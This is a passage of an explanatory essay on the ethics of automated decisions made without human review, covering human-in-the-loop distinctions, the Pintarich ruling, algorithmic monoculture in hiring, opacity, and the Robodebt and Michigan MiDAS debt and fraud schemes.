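# Automated decisions without a human in the loop: the ethical questions

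## What is an automated decision, and when is no human in the loop?

An automated decision is an outcome that software produces for a particular person or case and that takes effect without a human judging that case. For example, a bank's system may reject a loan application within seconds, a platform's software may close an account, or a benefits agency's computer may stop a payment because two databases list different addresses for the recipient. The software may be a few dozen handwritten rules, a statistical model, or an AI agent, which is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks unattended.

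Institutions have worked this way for a long time. Huggins recounts in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) that an official advisory body in Australia was already encouraging agencies in 2004 to design automated systems in line with the values of administrative law, such as fairness and openness. The ethical questions have grown as institutions have put automation to more uses. They include whether a person loses something when no official considers her case, even if the outcome is correct; who answers for a wrong outcome; and which decisions an institution may hand over to software at all.

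The *decision subject* is the person a decision concerns. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system to make decisions under its own authority. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) takes the term "deployer" from the European Union's AI Act, which distinguishes the deployer from the *provider*, the body that develops the system or puts it on the market. If a public agency buys its software from a contractor, the agency is the deployer and the contractor is the provider.

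A claim for a disability benefit illustrates most of the ways automated decisions can differ. The claimant fills in an online form about what she can and cannot do and uploads a letter from her doctor. Before she receives any money, a person or a computer has to check that the form is complete, assess how far her condition limits her, set an amount and start the payments. An agency could automate any of these steps, and could do so in quite different ways.

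### Where the rule comes from

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three forms of automation in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their book on fairness and machine learning.

The simplest kind of automation is coding an existing rule. Suppose the benefit regulations give points for each everyday task that a claimant cannot manage, and the agency pays from twelve points upward. Programmers write software that adds up the points, without any machine learning. The attraction is that the rule now applies in the same way every time. But translating regulations into code leaves more room for choice than it seems to. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, drawing on the legal scholar Danielle Citron, warn that programmers make mistakes and may decide for themselves what a vague policy means. If the regulations don't cover a claimant who can cook on good days but not on bad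 ones, a programmer has to pick an answer, and the software then applies it to every such claim.

Often there is no written rule, and experienced assessors read each file and form a view. An agency can then train a model on old files and the assessors' verdicts to predict what an assessor would conclude about a new file. The chapter's example of this kind of automation is the grading of school essays. Such a model can reduce inconsistency between assessors, but it can also reproduce their prejudices. It can also reach similar verdicts using different criteria. An essay grader that rewards sophisticated vocabulary, for example, may agree with teachers fairly well without checking whether the essay is logical or true.

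*Predictive optimisation*, the remaining form, starts from a measurable future outcome chosen by the agency, rather than from a written rule or past verdicts. A computer then finds which facts about people predict that outcome and how heavily each should count. A lender might pick repayment. A benefits agency might pick a return to work within two years, or the later discovery of an overpayment. The authors call this a radical departure from the traditional approach because officials now debate which outcome to predict instead of how much weight pain or fatigue deserves, which is mostly determined from the data.

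Having to set an explicit target can make decision-makers more candid about their goals. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing assistance, where authorities ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rents and seldom made their reasons explicit. An explicit target would have forced them to state their aims. The drawback is that considerations such as need or desert, which a committee can add to its criteria, have to be built into the target or left out. For example, a model that predicts a claimant's return to work doesn't measure whether the claimant needs the money in the meantime.

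Whether a human decides the case is a separate question. People can apply a learned rule by hand, as when a police force sends officers to areas a model has marked as risky. An official can read a predicted score and then decide for herself. The crude twelve-point rule, though, can run overnight with no one present.

### A gate or a switch

People usually describe the human role in an automated decision as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop", but they use these terms loosely. Baum and Laux point out that in computer science "human in the loop" covers both an annotator who labels training examples for a learning system and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. To make the terms clearer, they propose replacing the spatial picture with a causal test based on what happens to the decision if the person does nothing.

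A human is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. A human is *on the loop* if the process produces decisions whenever nobody outside it steps in, but she can prevent, change or override them. These are adjacent levels on an older, influential scale of "levels of automation". At level 5, the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6, it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. On that scale, the difference is one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's role has changed in kind.

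To see the difference, suppose the software has given the disability claimant nine points, three fewer than an award requires.

- **With a gate**, the refusal goes into an official's queue. If she is ill for a week, the claimant hears nothing for a week.
- **With a switch**, the refusal goes out at midnight on Friday unless the official stops it. If she is ill, it goes out.
- **With the human out of the loop**, the refusal goes out as soon as the software has finished. No official approves it, and none has a chance to stop it before it takes effect.

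Neither a right of appeal nor an auditor who samples last month's refusals alters the last arrangement, because both come after the refusal has taken effect. Baum and Laux would still place the auditor on the loop, in what they call an asynchronous mode, since she can correct how the system treats the next batch of claims. But she cannot reach this refusal in time, so for this claimant the human was out of the loop. The test is whether a person can intervene before the decision takes effect, however many hours that allows. If refusals are held until morning, for example, the official can still stop them.

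A person who has a veto but no time to use it is not in the loop. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency faster than its driver could respond. A person can at most set the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, which they call anticipatory control. They suspect that people will have to supervise AI agents largely in this way, because agents may act too fast, too opaquely and in too great numbers for anyone to catch individual errors. If a benefits system were supervised this way, people would have thought about its limits, perhaps carefully, but nobody would have considered the individual claimant's case.

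The same car shows that one process can mix all these arrangements. It changes lanes only when the driver confirms, so the driver is a gate. It chooses its route, but the driver can overrule it, so there the driver is a switch. In emergency braking the driver is neither. A benefits agency could easily have a similar mix. Its software might reject incomplete forms with no official involved, hold every award until an official signs, and adjust the monthly payments by itself while a supervisor watches a list of unusual changes. The agency could truthfully say that a human approves every award, even though a claimant whose doctor's letter failed to upload would be rejected before any official saw the claim. Saying that a system has a human in the loop therefore means little without specifying the step.

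Having a human in the loop also doesn't guarantee that the human pays careful attention. An official whose sign-off is mandatory is in the loop even if she clicks "approve" four hundred times a day without opening a file, though Baum and Laux are clear that such rubber-stamping is not useful oversight. They add that two people in the same causal position can differ in how far their judgement is their own. A judge may weigh a risk score against her own reading of the case, while a surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display is just as much in the loop but relies on it to see boundaries between tissues that she could not otherwise make out. A refusal that an official approves unread has a human in the loop but is still an automated decision, which makes the European legal phrase "based solely on automated processing" hard to apply. A supervisor who reviews the refusal and lets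 it stand is a harder case, which belongs with the ethics of omission.

### Can software decide at all?

One might object that software cannot decide anything, since only a mind can make a decision. Australian courts faced a version of this objection in a dispute about a tax letter.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An official, Mr Celantano, discussed the request with both men and then entered some details into a computer template. The system generated and sent a letter, which Mr Celantano did not read. In the letter the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, "inclusive of" an estimated interest charge. Relying on the letter, Mr Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. The office later told him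 that it had issued the letter in error, and in May 2016 it waived only part of the interest. He went to court, arguing that the office had already used its power to waive the interest in December 2014 and could not use it again.

The Federal Court of Australia, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), ruled against Mr Pintarich by two to one. The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him that the letter naturally meant the lump sum would clear the whole debt. But they held that a decision to waive the interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter supplied the outward expression, but Mr Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and wrongly believed he had no authority to waive so large a sum. The two judges conceded that people might think the result unfair and that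 it might leave taxpayers unsure whether they could rely on official letters, but they thought the facts unusual and unlikely to recur often. They also acknowledged that their two-part account of a decision might not fit every legal issue.

Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that decisions usually involve a human mental process, but thought that this "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", given that government departments already relied on automated systems for decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the act fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. In his view, an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it and signs it without checking has still made a decision, and the same is true if the letter comes from a template. He thought that letting an agency disown what it had sent out because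 its officer privately had something else in mind would contradict basic principles of administrative law. In October 2018 the High Court declined to hear a further appeal, which Huggins regards as a missed opportunity.

Kerr seems to have the stronger argument on reliance, because the majority's rule lets an agency use its own inattention as a defence. But no software assessed Mr Pintarich's request. A person meant to send one letter and the machine produced another, so the ruling does not settle what happens when Parliament has given a computer the power to decide. Kerr cited one such law, the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own. Huggins reports a journalist's 2017 count of 29 provisions, across 11 federal agencies, that expressly authorise computers to decide on an officer's behalf.

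For ethical purposes, a decision is better defined by its outcome than by the thought behind it. The claimant's payment stops whether or not anybody concluded that it should, and if a decision required a mental process, then the less thought an agency gave to her case, the less she could challenge. "Decision" here therefore means an outcome that takes effect for a particular person. Using the word this way does not imply that software deliberates or can deserve blame. Baum and Laux use it more broadly, for any output of a process, including recommendations. A score that an official is free to ignore is not yet a decision in the sense used here.

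### A disability scheme and an employment inquiry

The closest real counterpart to the imagined claim is Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for disabled people. It had more than 760,000 participants in the first half of 2026, according to a Korean newspaper report, Asia Today's *복지천국 호주는 옛말?*. That figure does not show how many of the scheme's decisions were automated. In May the Human Technology Institute (2026) told a Senate committee that a bill to reform the scheme, as introduced, would enable the agency's chief executive to automate many types of administrative decision. A July fact sheet, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), described the automation more modestly, giving the processing of claims and payments as examples. Parliament passed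 the bill on 19 August 2026 (NDIS, 2026). An amendment obliges the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start.

Planning is the step that settles what support a participant receives. In December 2025 the agency promised that trained staff would always approve plans. Earlier that month *The Guardian* had reported an internal briefing which suggested that computers would generate the plans and staff would be unable to amend them. *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS*, in Dubbo Photo News, describes both accounts. They could both be true. Every plan would then need staff approval, but staff could not change it and would lack *discretion*, the authority, in a particular case, to depart from a rule or to weigh facts that the rule leaves out.

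Private employers make automated decisions on a smaller scale, and some may not realise that they do. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, looked into the practices of more than 30 employers and concluded in March 2026 that most organisations did not recognise that they were making decisions by software alone, without the safeguards the law requires.

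## What makes an automated decision ethically different from a human one?

An employer might defend using software to reject job applicants by pointing out that recruiters rejected people too, often after a glance at the CV. An ethical objection to the change has to identify a difference that matters even if software and recruiters make mistakes equally often, since which of them makes more is a separate, empirical question. The main candidates are when people exercise their judgement, how rigid the criteria are, how widely a single rule applies, how fast the process is and how opaque it is.

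### People judge earlier

As Huq explains in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), people contribute to automated decisions too, so the difference can't simply be that no one is involved. Engineers choose the type of model, pick the training data, which usually records what other people did, and adjust the system until its results look acceptable. Other staff maintain it once it is running. If the European legal phrase "based solely on automated processing" meant free of any human contribution, it would not apply to any decision.

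Huq suggests that the complaint is better understood as one about timing. An official judges a claim while the case is in front of her, but when software handles it, people have done nearly all their judging before the claimant fills in the form. Huq compares this with lawyers' distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, and drivers know what it requires before they set off. A duty to drive carefully is a standard, because a court works out what it required only after looking at how a particular person drove. Someone who asks for a human decision wants part of the judging to happen late, as it does with a standard.

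But Huq also thinks that the preference for a late judge needs some further moral ground, or it is little more than a matter of taste. He seems right. Legislators settle things in advance all the time, and a speed limit doesn't wrong drivers merely because nobody considered them individually. Timing matters because of what people cannot know early. An official who judges late can notice a fact that nobody foresaw, or hear about it from the claimant. The engineers of a predictive optimisation system may never have even imagined a claimant like this one. So the objection to early judgement is mostly an objection to how a system handles facts that nobody foresaw.

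### Facts the form leaves out

An institution that automates its decisions usually has to list the relevant facts beforehand, and people can then supply only the information the list covers. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a system that assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-paid caregiver. The system had a field for foot problems, and an assessor who visited one person entered that there were none because the person was an amputee.

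Anyone who knew why the agency was asking about feet would have seen that this answer defeated the purpose of the question. The assessor was human and had met the person, but no one in the process had the discretion to weigh a fact that the form had no room for. A clerk with a paper form and strict orders might have produced the same result. Automation is therefore one of several ways to remove discretion, though an unusually thorough one.

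The best defence of rigidity is that it protects people. An official who is free to consider unlisted facts may also consider a claimant's accent or surname, and claimants who know the criteria in advance can plan around them. These are good reasons to limit discretion but much weaker reasons to abolish it, because sometimes a rule plainly defeats its purpose, and an official who corrects the amputee's form is not acting on prejudice.

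Newer software, such as a language model, can read a doctor's letter or a whole CV, so nobody has to foresee each relevant fact and create a field for it. Such a model might well detect the amputation. But the deployer still has to decide beforehand whether the system may depart from the rule because of what it finds, and the claimant has no assurance that the system gave the fact a sensible weight. Rigidity is a real moral difference between software that applies fixed rules to fixed fields and an official with discretion. The difference is smaller when software reads free text, and depends on how much authority the deployer gives it.

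### The case for uniformity

There is also a strong argument for applying one rule in the same way to everyone. Officials disagree with one another, and the same official may judge differently from one day to the next. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation *noise*. Huq cites a 2017 study of asylum decisions by Daniel Chen and Jess Eagel, which found that factors relevant to the case explained only about a third of the outcomes. Some of the rest may not be noise, since a judge may respond to things that the data don't record, such as how convincingly a witness speaks. But an applicant has a serious complaint if her safety depends partly on which judge she gets. A program that returns the same answer for the same file would remove that dependence.

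Automating a decision would not remove every kind of arbitrariness. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan take a distinction from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman. An institution's decisions may be arbitrary because they are inconsistent, so that similar people get different answers, or because the institution has no good reason for its criterion, however consistently it applies it. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is consistent, but the colour has nothing to do with winning races.

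Software largely removes inconsistency, but it can still apply a bad criterion without exception. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes a test of Retorio, a tool that scores job applicants from video. The same recording got a much higher score after someone digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate. Narayanan suspects that the tool had learned superficial associations like this because its training data contained no real signs of job skills. A human recruiter might also favor candidates with bookshelves, but the next recruiter probably wouldn't share that preference.

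Creel and Hellman think that a single private employer or lender generally doesn't wrong the people it rejects by using a pointless criterion. Such an employer serves its own aims badly, but it is hard to see why it should owe applicants a duty to serve those aims well. Racial discrimination and broken promises are wrong for other reasons. By contrast, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan hold that when the stakes are high, decision-makers owe people a justification out of respect for their interests, and that the chance to try another employer does little to change this.

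The disagreement matters less when people can't turn to another decision-maker. According to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, the law requires governments to have rational grounds for their rules because a government is often the only body that can grant what a person needs. A job applicant is in a similar position if most employers in her field use the same screening software.

### One mistake at ten employers

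Creel and Hellman call a system that dominates a whole sector in this way an "algorithmic leviathan". One employer's odd rule is a nuisance, but if the same rule governs most jobs or loans, it can shut a person out of an important part of life. They argue that exclusion on this scale requires a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. If the exclusion is broad enough, even a rule that serves the employers' aims might not be justified.

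Some arithmetic brings out what changes. Suppose that a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, each of which would wrongly reject her with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject her is

0.2¹⁰ = 0.0000001024,

or about once in ten million times. If the ten employers share one system that looks at the same facts about her, they all make the mistake or none of them does. The probability that all ten reject her is then 0.2, or one time in five.

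Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, nearly every qualified applicant still gets several offers, but if they share one system, all ten reject the same fifth of qualified applicants and make offers to the rest. The average qualified applicant receives two wrongful rejections in either case, so an auditor who examined each employer separately would not notice the difference.

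Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes. The best evidence of where they lie comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played short computer games that were meant to measure traits such as altruism and appetite for risk. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least fifty current employees from those of random people in its database, then used it to decide whether to recommend each applicant. Employers made the final decision, but with an average of 2,404 applications per position they were unlikely to look at people whom the model had not recommended, so the researchers treat a missing recommendation as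 a rejection.

Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendations. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 42%, the figure would have been roughly 3%. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendations. For every number of applications, total rejection was more common than it would have been if the decisions had been independent.

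Pymetrics's reuse of data helps explain this. It kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and used them again for any new application, so one poor performance could affect someone's applications for most of a year. Forty-two models served more than one employer, but few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers. Most of the overlap seems to have come from different models that weighed the same results in similar ways.

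Because the software was deterministic, the researchers could also test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models and got usable results for 939 people, each of whom was recommended by at least 52 models. Nobody applies for every job, so in a more realistic simulation people applied only for positions connected to their real choices through other applicants. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below one in a thousand. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

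Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of the applicants' ability, so it is unknown how many of the rejections were mistakes. Some people fit few jobs, and competent recruiters would agree about them too. The researchers compare their results with an experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, every company rejected an applicant about as often as would be expected if the companies decided independently. But the experimenters had designed the fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had few differences in quality to agree about. The comparison therefore can't show that human recruiters would have spread their rejections more evenly among the real pymetrics applicants. The study by Bommasani and colleagues does establish that rejections cluster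 on the same people when employers use one vendor.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, give some reason to doubt that it would help if employers bought from different vendors. They compared 71 language models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but the more accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies.

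Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which twenty employers used language models to rank real CVs for the same job and each interviewed the top quarter. If the employers had ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰ of the applicants, or about 0.3%, would have got no interview. If all twenty had used the same ranking, the figure would have been 75%. When each employer picked a model at random from the available set, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Here too, some of the agreement could be legitimate, because good judges of CVs should agree more often than random rankings would. No real employer took part, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, an applicant can't assume that models from different vendors will judge a CV independently.

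### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, find a gap in the argument about exclusion. Employers who reject one applicant usually hire another. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the employers share a system, though sharing one changes who those ten people are.

They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms that hire one person each, one after the other. Suppose we know nothing about the software, so every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and a given candidate misses out in the two that place her last. If the firms rank separately, there are 36 combinations, and she misses out in 12. Her risk is one in three either way. Separate rankings can even leave a candidate jobless when both firms rank her second, since each firm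 may have a different favourite.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that candidates don't all have equal claims to a job, and that fairness may require giving it to those with the strongest claims, even if separate systems would give more people a chance. They also think a decent shared system would respond to new qualifications and recent performance, so it wouldn't reject the same people year after year. That is a fair reply in theory, but the pymetrics models worked from stored game results and took no account of what an applicant had learned or achieved since.

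Hedden and Raghavan point out a limit to the argument about fixed numbers. If every firm hired anyone who scored above a set threshold, separate systems would leave fewer people without work than a shared one. They set this case aside because it implausibly assumes that separate systems create extra jobs. But many automated decisions work by threshold. A bank can open an account for everyone who passes its checks. A benefits agency should pay everyone who qualifies, and a platform doesn't have to close one account to keep another open. When a shared error excludes someone in these cases, no one else receives what she lost. The ten-employer arithmetic therefore applies better to bank accounts than to jobs.

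Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that shared systems waste information. In a model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, two firms can each gain by switching to a more accurate shared method, yet together hire worse candidates than if both had kept their own. Two independent judgements contain more information than the same judgement used twice. Combining many methods into a single score could solve the problem, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure that this is practical. The loss falls mainly on employers and the better candidates they overlook, and it doesn't show that a shared system treats rejected people unjustly.

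### Speed

Machines have long been faster than people without causing much moral alarm. Huq points out that no one can run as fast as a car or do sums as quickly as a pocket calculator, and he regards the larger capacity of machine learning as the same kind of change. Speed is also often good for the person affected by the decision, since a claimant with no income would rather have a correct answer tonight than in three months.

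The scale of automated decisions matters morally because errors can multiply before anybody notices them. If an official decides twenty claims a day and misreads a rule that affects one claim in ten, a supervisor who checks her work after five days will find about ten wrong decisions. Software that applies the same misreading to 20,000 claims a day will have made about 10,000 wrong decisions by then. Once the agency finds the fault, the software can recalculate all of them overnight, which no official could do, but this does little for someone who has already missed her rent.

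The speed of automated decisions multiplies whatever is wrong with the rule and leaves less time for a person to step in, but it is not wrong in itself. Deployers can slow the process by holding refusals for a day or starting with a small batch of cases, so the harm results partly from their choice not to.

### Opacity

Many people object to automated decisions because no one can explain them. A neural network may combine thousands of inputs in ways its own designers can't explain. Companies often also keep the details secret, but Huq gives this secrecy little weight because the law also lets firms stop employees from sharing technical information.

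Huq's main reply is that human minds are opaque too. We have no accepted theory of how the brain reaches a conclusion, and people often can't say why they reached theirs. We manage by asking them questions and judging whether the answers are believable, and courts have elaborate rules of evidence for doing this well. Investigators have comparable tools for software. They can change one input and see whether the outcome changes, approximate a complicated model with a simpler one, or require a system to keep a record that no one can secretly alter. Huq concludes that nobody can say in general whether human minds or software are harder to understand.

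Software is in one respect easier to examine than people are, because it can judge applicants afresh, with no memory of its earlier verdicts. Bommasani and colleagues tested the pymetrics models this way on 939 people, which nobody could do with hundreds of recruiters. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of about 0.9. American regulators may start to investigate when the ratio is below 0.8. The combined figure hid the fact that in about one in ten positions, the ratio for Black applicants was significantly below 0.8. Such testing requires access, which pymetrics granted voluntarily, and the researchers expect that few other vendors will do the same.

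The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, whom Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan quote, argues that institutions ask their officials for reasons precisely because officials are inscrutable and prone to bias and error. Institutions don't expect an accurate report of what went on in the official's head, but a written reason gives the claimant something to dispute and a supervisor something to check. Human opacity is therefore an argument for demanding reasons from any process that decides about people, including an automated one. Whether institutions have a duty to give reasons in every case is a further question, but Strandburg's point means that the important comparison is between decisions with reasons and decisions without them, and both software and people can make either kind.

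### The comparison with a bureaucracy

Strandburg's answer points to a more general problem with comparing software to a single official. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* rejects that comparison because institutions rarely let one person decide as she sees fit who gets a job, a loan or a university place. They use written criteria, divide the work among several people and often provide a way to challenge the result. They adopted these arrangements partly because individuals are inconsistent and biased. The right comparison is therefore with the bureaucracy that the software replaces, which already had its own imperfect remedies for noise.

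Some of the differences between automated and human decisions shrink when the comparison is with a bureaucracy. Bureaucracies have always made some judgements in advance, by writing rules before the cases arrive. Opacity becomes a matter of whether the institution gives reasons, and many bureaucracies have failed to do so. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan don't idealise bureaucracies, which can be as capricious as any individual and much more dehumanising.

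Automated decisions can be more rigid than human ones. Offices are rigid too, but an applicant can tell a loan officer about a mistake in her credit file, whereas an online form may offer no way to report it. If nobody in the process has discretion, even an obviously absurd decision can go through. Automation can also make it harder to identify anyone answerable for the result.

Uniformity has to be judged separately for public agencies and private firms. A national benefits agency applied one set of rules to everybody long before it had computers, and a claimant could never take her case to a rival agency. Automation removes arbitrary variation between its caseworkers, but it also makes it less likely that a sympathetic official will spot an error in the rule. Private employers had separate bureaucracies, each with its own habits and blind spots. When they use the same vendor, their mistakes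 become correlated, which is the most distinctive change that automation brings. This is also hard for any one employer to detect, since each sees only its own rejections.

Narayanan concludes that the useful question is how to design "algorithmic bureaucracies". He counts the lack of explanations, appeals and similar protections in individual cases among the root causes of harm from automated decisions, and he thinks audits for bias have drawn attention away from this lack. The technology doesn't prevent deployers from adding such protections. They would help most when a person's facts don't fit the form. They would help less with errors that many employers share, because a successful appeal to one employer leaves the other nine rejections in place. They also cost money, since an agency would have to keep paying someone to correct the amputee's form, and saving on staff is often a reason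 to automate.

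## What goes wrong when nobody reviews the individual case?

An agency that automates its decisions saves on staff who usually did more than apply the rules. A caseworker reviewing a file could notice that a rule had been programmed incorrectly, consider something the form didn't cover, or stop a result that made no sense. If the agency wanted money back from someone, she also had to find evidence that the person owed it. Her salary covered all of this work, and an agency that automated her job could lose it without deciding to.

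Several public agencies in Australia and the United States stopped having a person review each case, with bad results. It is hard to tell how much of the harm came from automation, though, because some of the agencies were also carrying out a harsh or unlawful policy that caseworkers could have carried out by hand. Working this out requires imagining the same policy with a person reviewing each case, and specifying what that person would have been allowed to do.

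### Robodebt's equal fortnights

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 as a budget measure. The Department of Human Services used it to try to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on a recipient's earnings in each fortnight, which she had to report. The tax office's figure covered the whole year, so the department used *income averaging*, dividing the year's earnings equally among its 26 fortnights. According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, the system compared the reported earnings with the tax office's data and sent a debt notice without human oversight if the comparison suggested an overpayment.

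Suppose a woman works for thirteen fortnights and earns A$2,000 in each. She then loses her job and spends the other thirteen fortnights of the tax year on benefit. She earns nothing in that time and correctly reports nothing. Averaging assigns to every fortnight

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000,

so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 in each of her thirteen fortnights on benefit, or A$13,000 altogether.

The size of the debt this creates depends on the benefit's income test. In an invented but typical test, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce it by half of A$900, or A$450. Over thirteen fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although she actually owes nothing.

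Suppose a man also earns A$26,000 in thirteen fortnights, but claims benefit throughout them and reports no earnings. He spends the rest of the year without work or benefit. At A$2,000 a fortnight he was entitled to nothing, so he owes 13 × A$500 = A$6,500. Averaging gives him a bill of A$5,850, the same as hers. The yearly total can't be used to tell the honest claimant from the dishonest one, because entitlement depends on when the money came in, which the total doesn't show.

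Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned about the same amount all year. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who studied the method for the later public inquiry points out that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. The method fits students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. These are the people one would expect to move on and off benefits. An official who looked at the woman's file would have seen that her claim began when her job ended, an obvious explanation for the mismatch.

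### Who has to prove the debt

A mismatch between two databases is a good reason to ask questions. Before Robodebt, an officer who found one could ask the employer for payroll records and work out what the person had earned in each fortnight. Under Robodebt, the department instead told recipients to account for their past earnings, and used their average earnings if they didn't. This shifted the burden of proof from the department to the recipient, who might have had to find payslips from a casual job she had left five years earlier.

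This reversal matters more than the arithmetic. A crude average does a great deal of harm if an agency treats it as proof, but little if the agency uses it only to choose which files to investigate, because investigators can then check payroll records and clear the innocent. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that an averaged figure alone could not establish a debt, and the court ruled that the debt in that case was unlawful.

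The burden of proof can be reversed even when people review each case. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* mentions the British Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over twenty years because of flawed accounting software. Prosecutors and judges dealt with each case individually. But for much of that time, English courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless somebody produced evidence that it hadn't, and a postmaster was badly placed to find faults in the Post Office's software. Human review doesn't protect people if the reviewer accepts the computer's figure as proof. Researchers have run separate experiments on how often reviewers catch errors.

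### What Robodebt cost, and who is to blame

Counts of robodebt's victims differ, partly because they measure different things. The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government statement, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Some recipients went without food. Mothers told the inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

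The government set up that inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, in August 2022 under the former judge Catherine Holmes. It heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and reported in July 2023. It found that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor in line with the law on calculating income. In her preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Holmes calls averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" and says she was startled by the many other ways the scheme failed the public. Witnesses described officials who ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, but the government continued the scheme for almost three more years.

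Victims are still waiting for some of the compensation. In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. The victims' lawyers later reopened the case because the Royal Commission had uncovered new information. On 23 June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the debts it had tried to recover. The government expected to pay the victims before the end of 2026. In September it announced laws to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation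 payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

Automation deserves only part of the blame. Averaging only required dividing by 26, and staff did it by hand in an early phase of the scheme. Clerks ordered to treat the average as proof would have raised the same unlawful debts, only more slowly. Officials who still had to obtain payroll records would have found that the woman in the example owed nothing. The damage came from dropping that step. Automation made dropping it attractive, because the department could never have pursued hundreds of thousands of people if staff had needed to investigate each one. Robodebt is strong evidence against raising debts without investigation, but it provides little evidence about whether software applies a sound rule worse than people do.

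People did review some of the debts afterwards. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to benefit decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases. A member could set aside one person's debt, but the department kept sending the same notice to everybody else. Reviewing individual cases can expose a bad rule only if somebody collects the results and has to act on them.

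### Fraud findings in Michigan

The US state of Michigan made a similar mistake two years before Robodebt began. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud in unemployment benefit claims. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the system could spread those wages evenly over the quarter's weeks. Someone who had worked for six weeks and then claimed benefit for seven might therefore appear to have been paid while unemployed.

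Besides demanding repayment after such a mismatch, the agency used the system to send the person a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer had reason to check. If she didn't reply in time, the system could record a finding of fraud. Fraud normally means that someone deceived the agency on purpose. Wage records alone can't show that, and a missing reply is even weaker evidence when the person may never have seen the questions. State law set the penalty at up to four times the overpayment, plus interest, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

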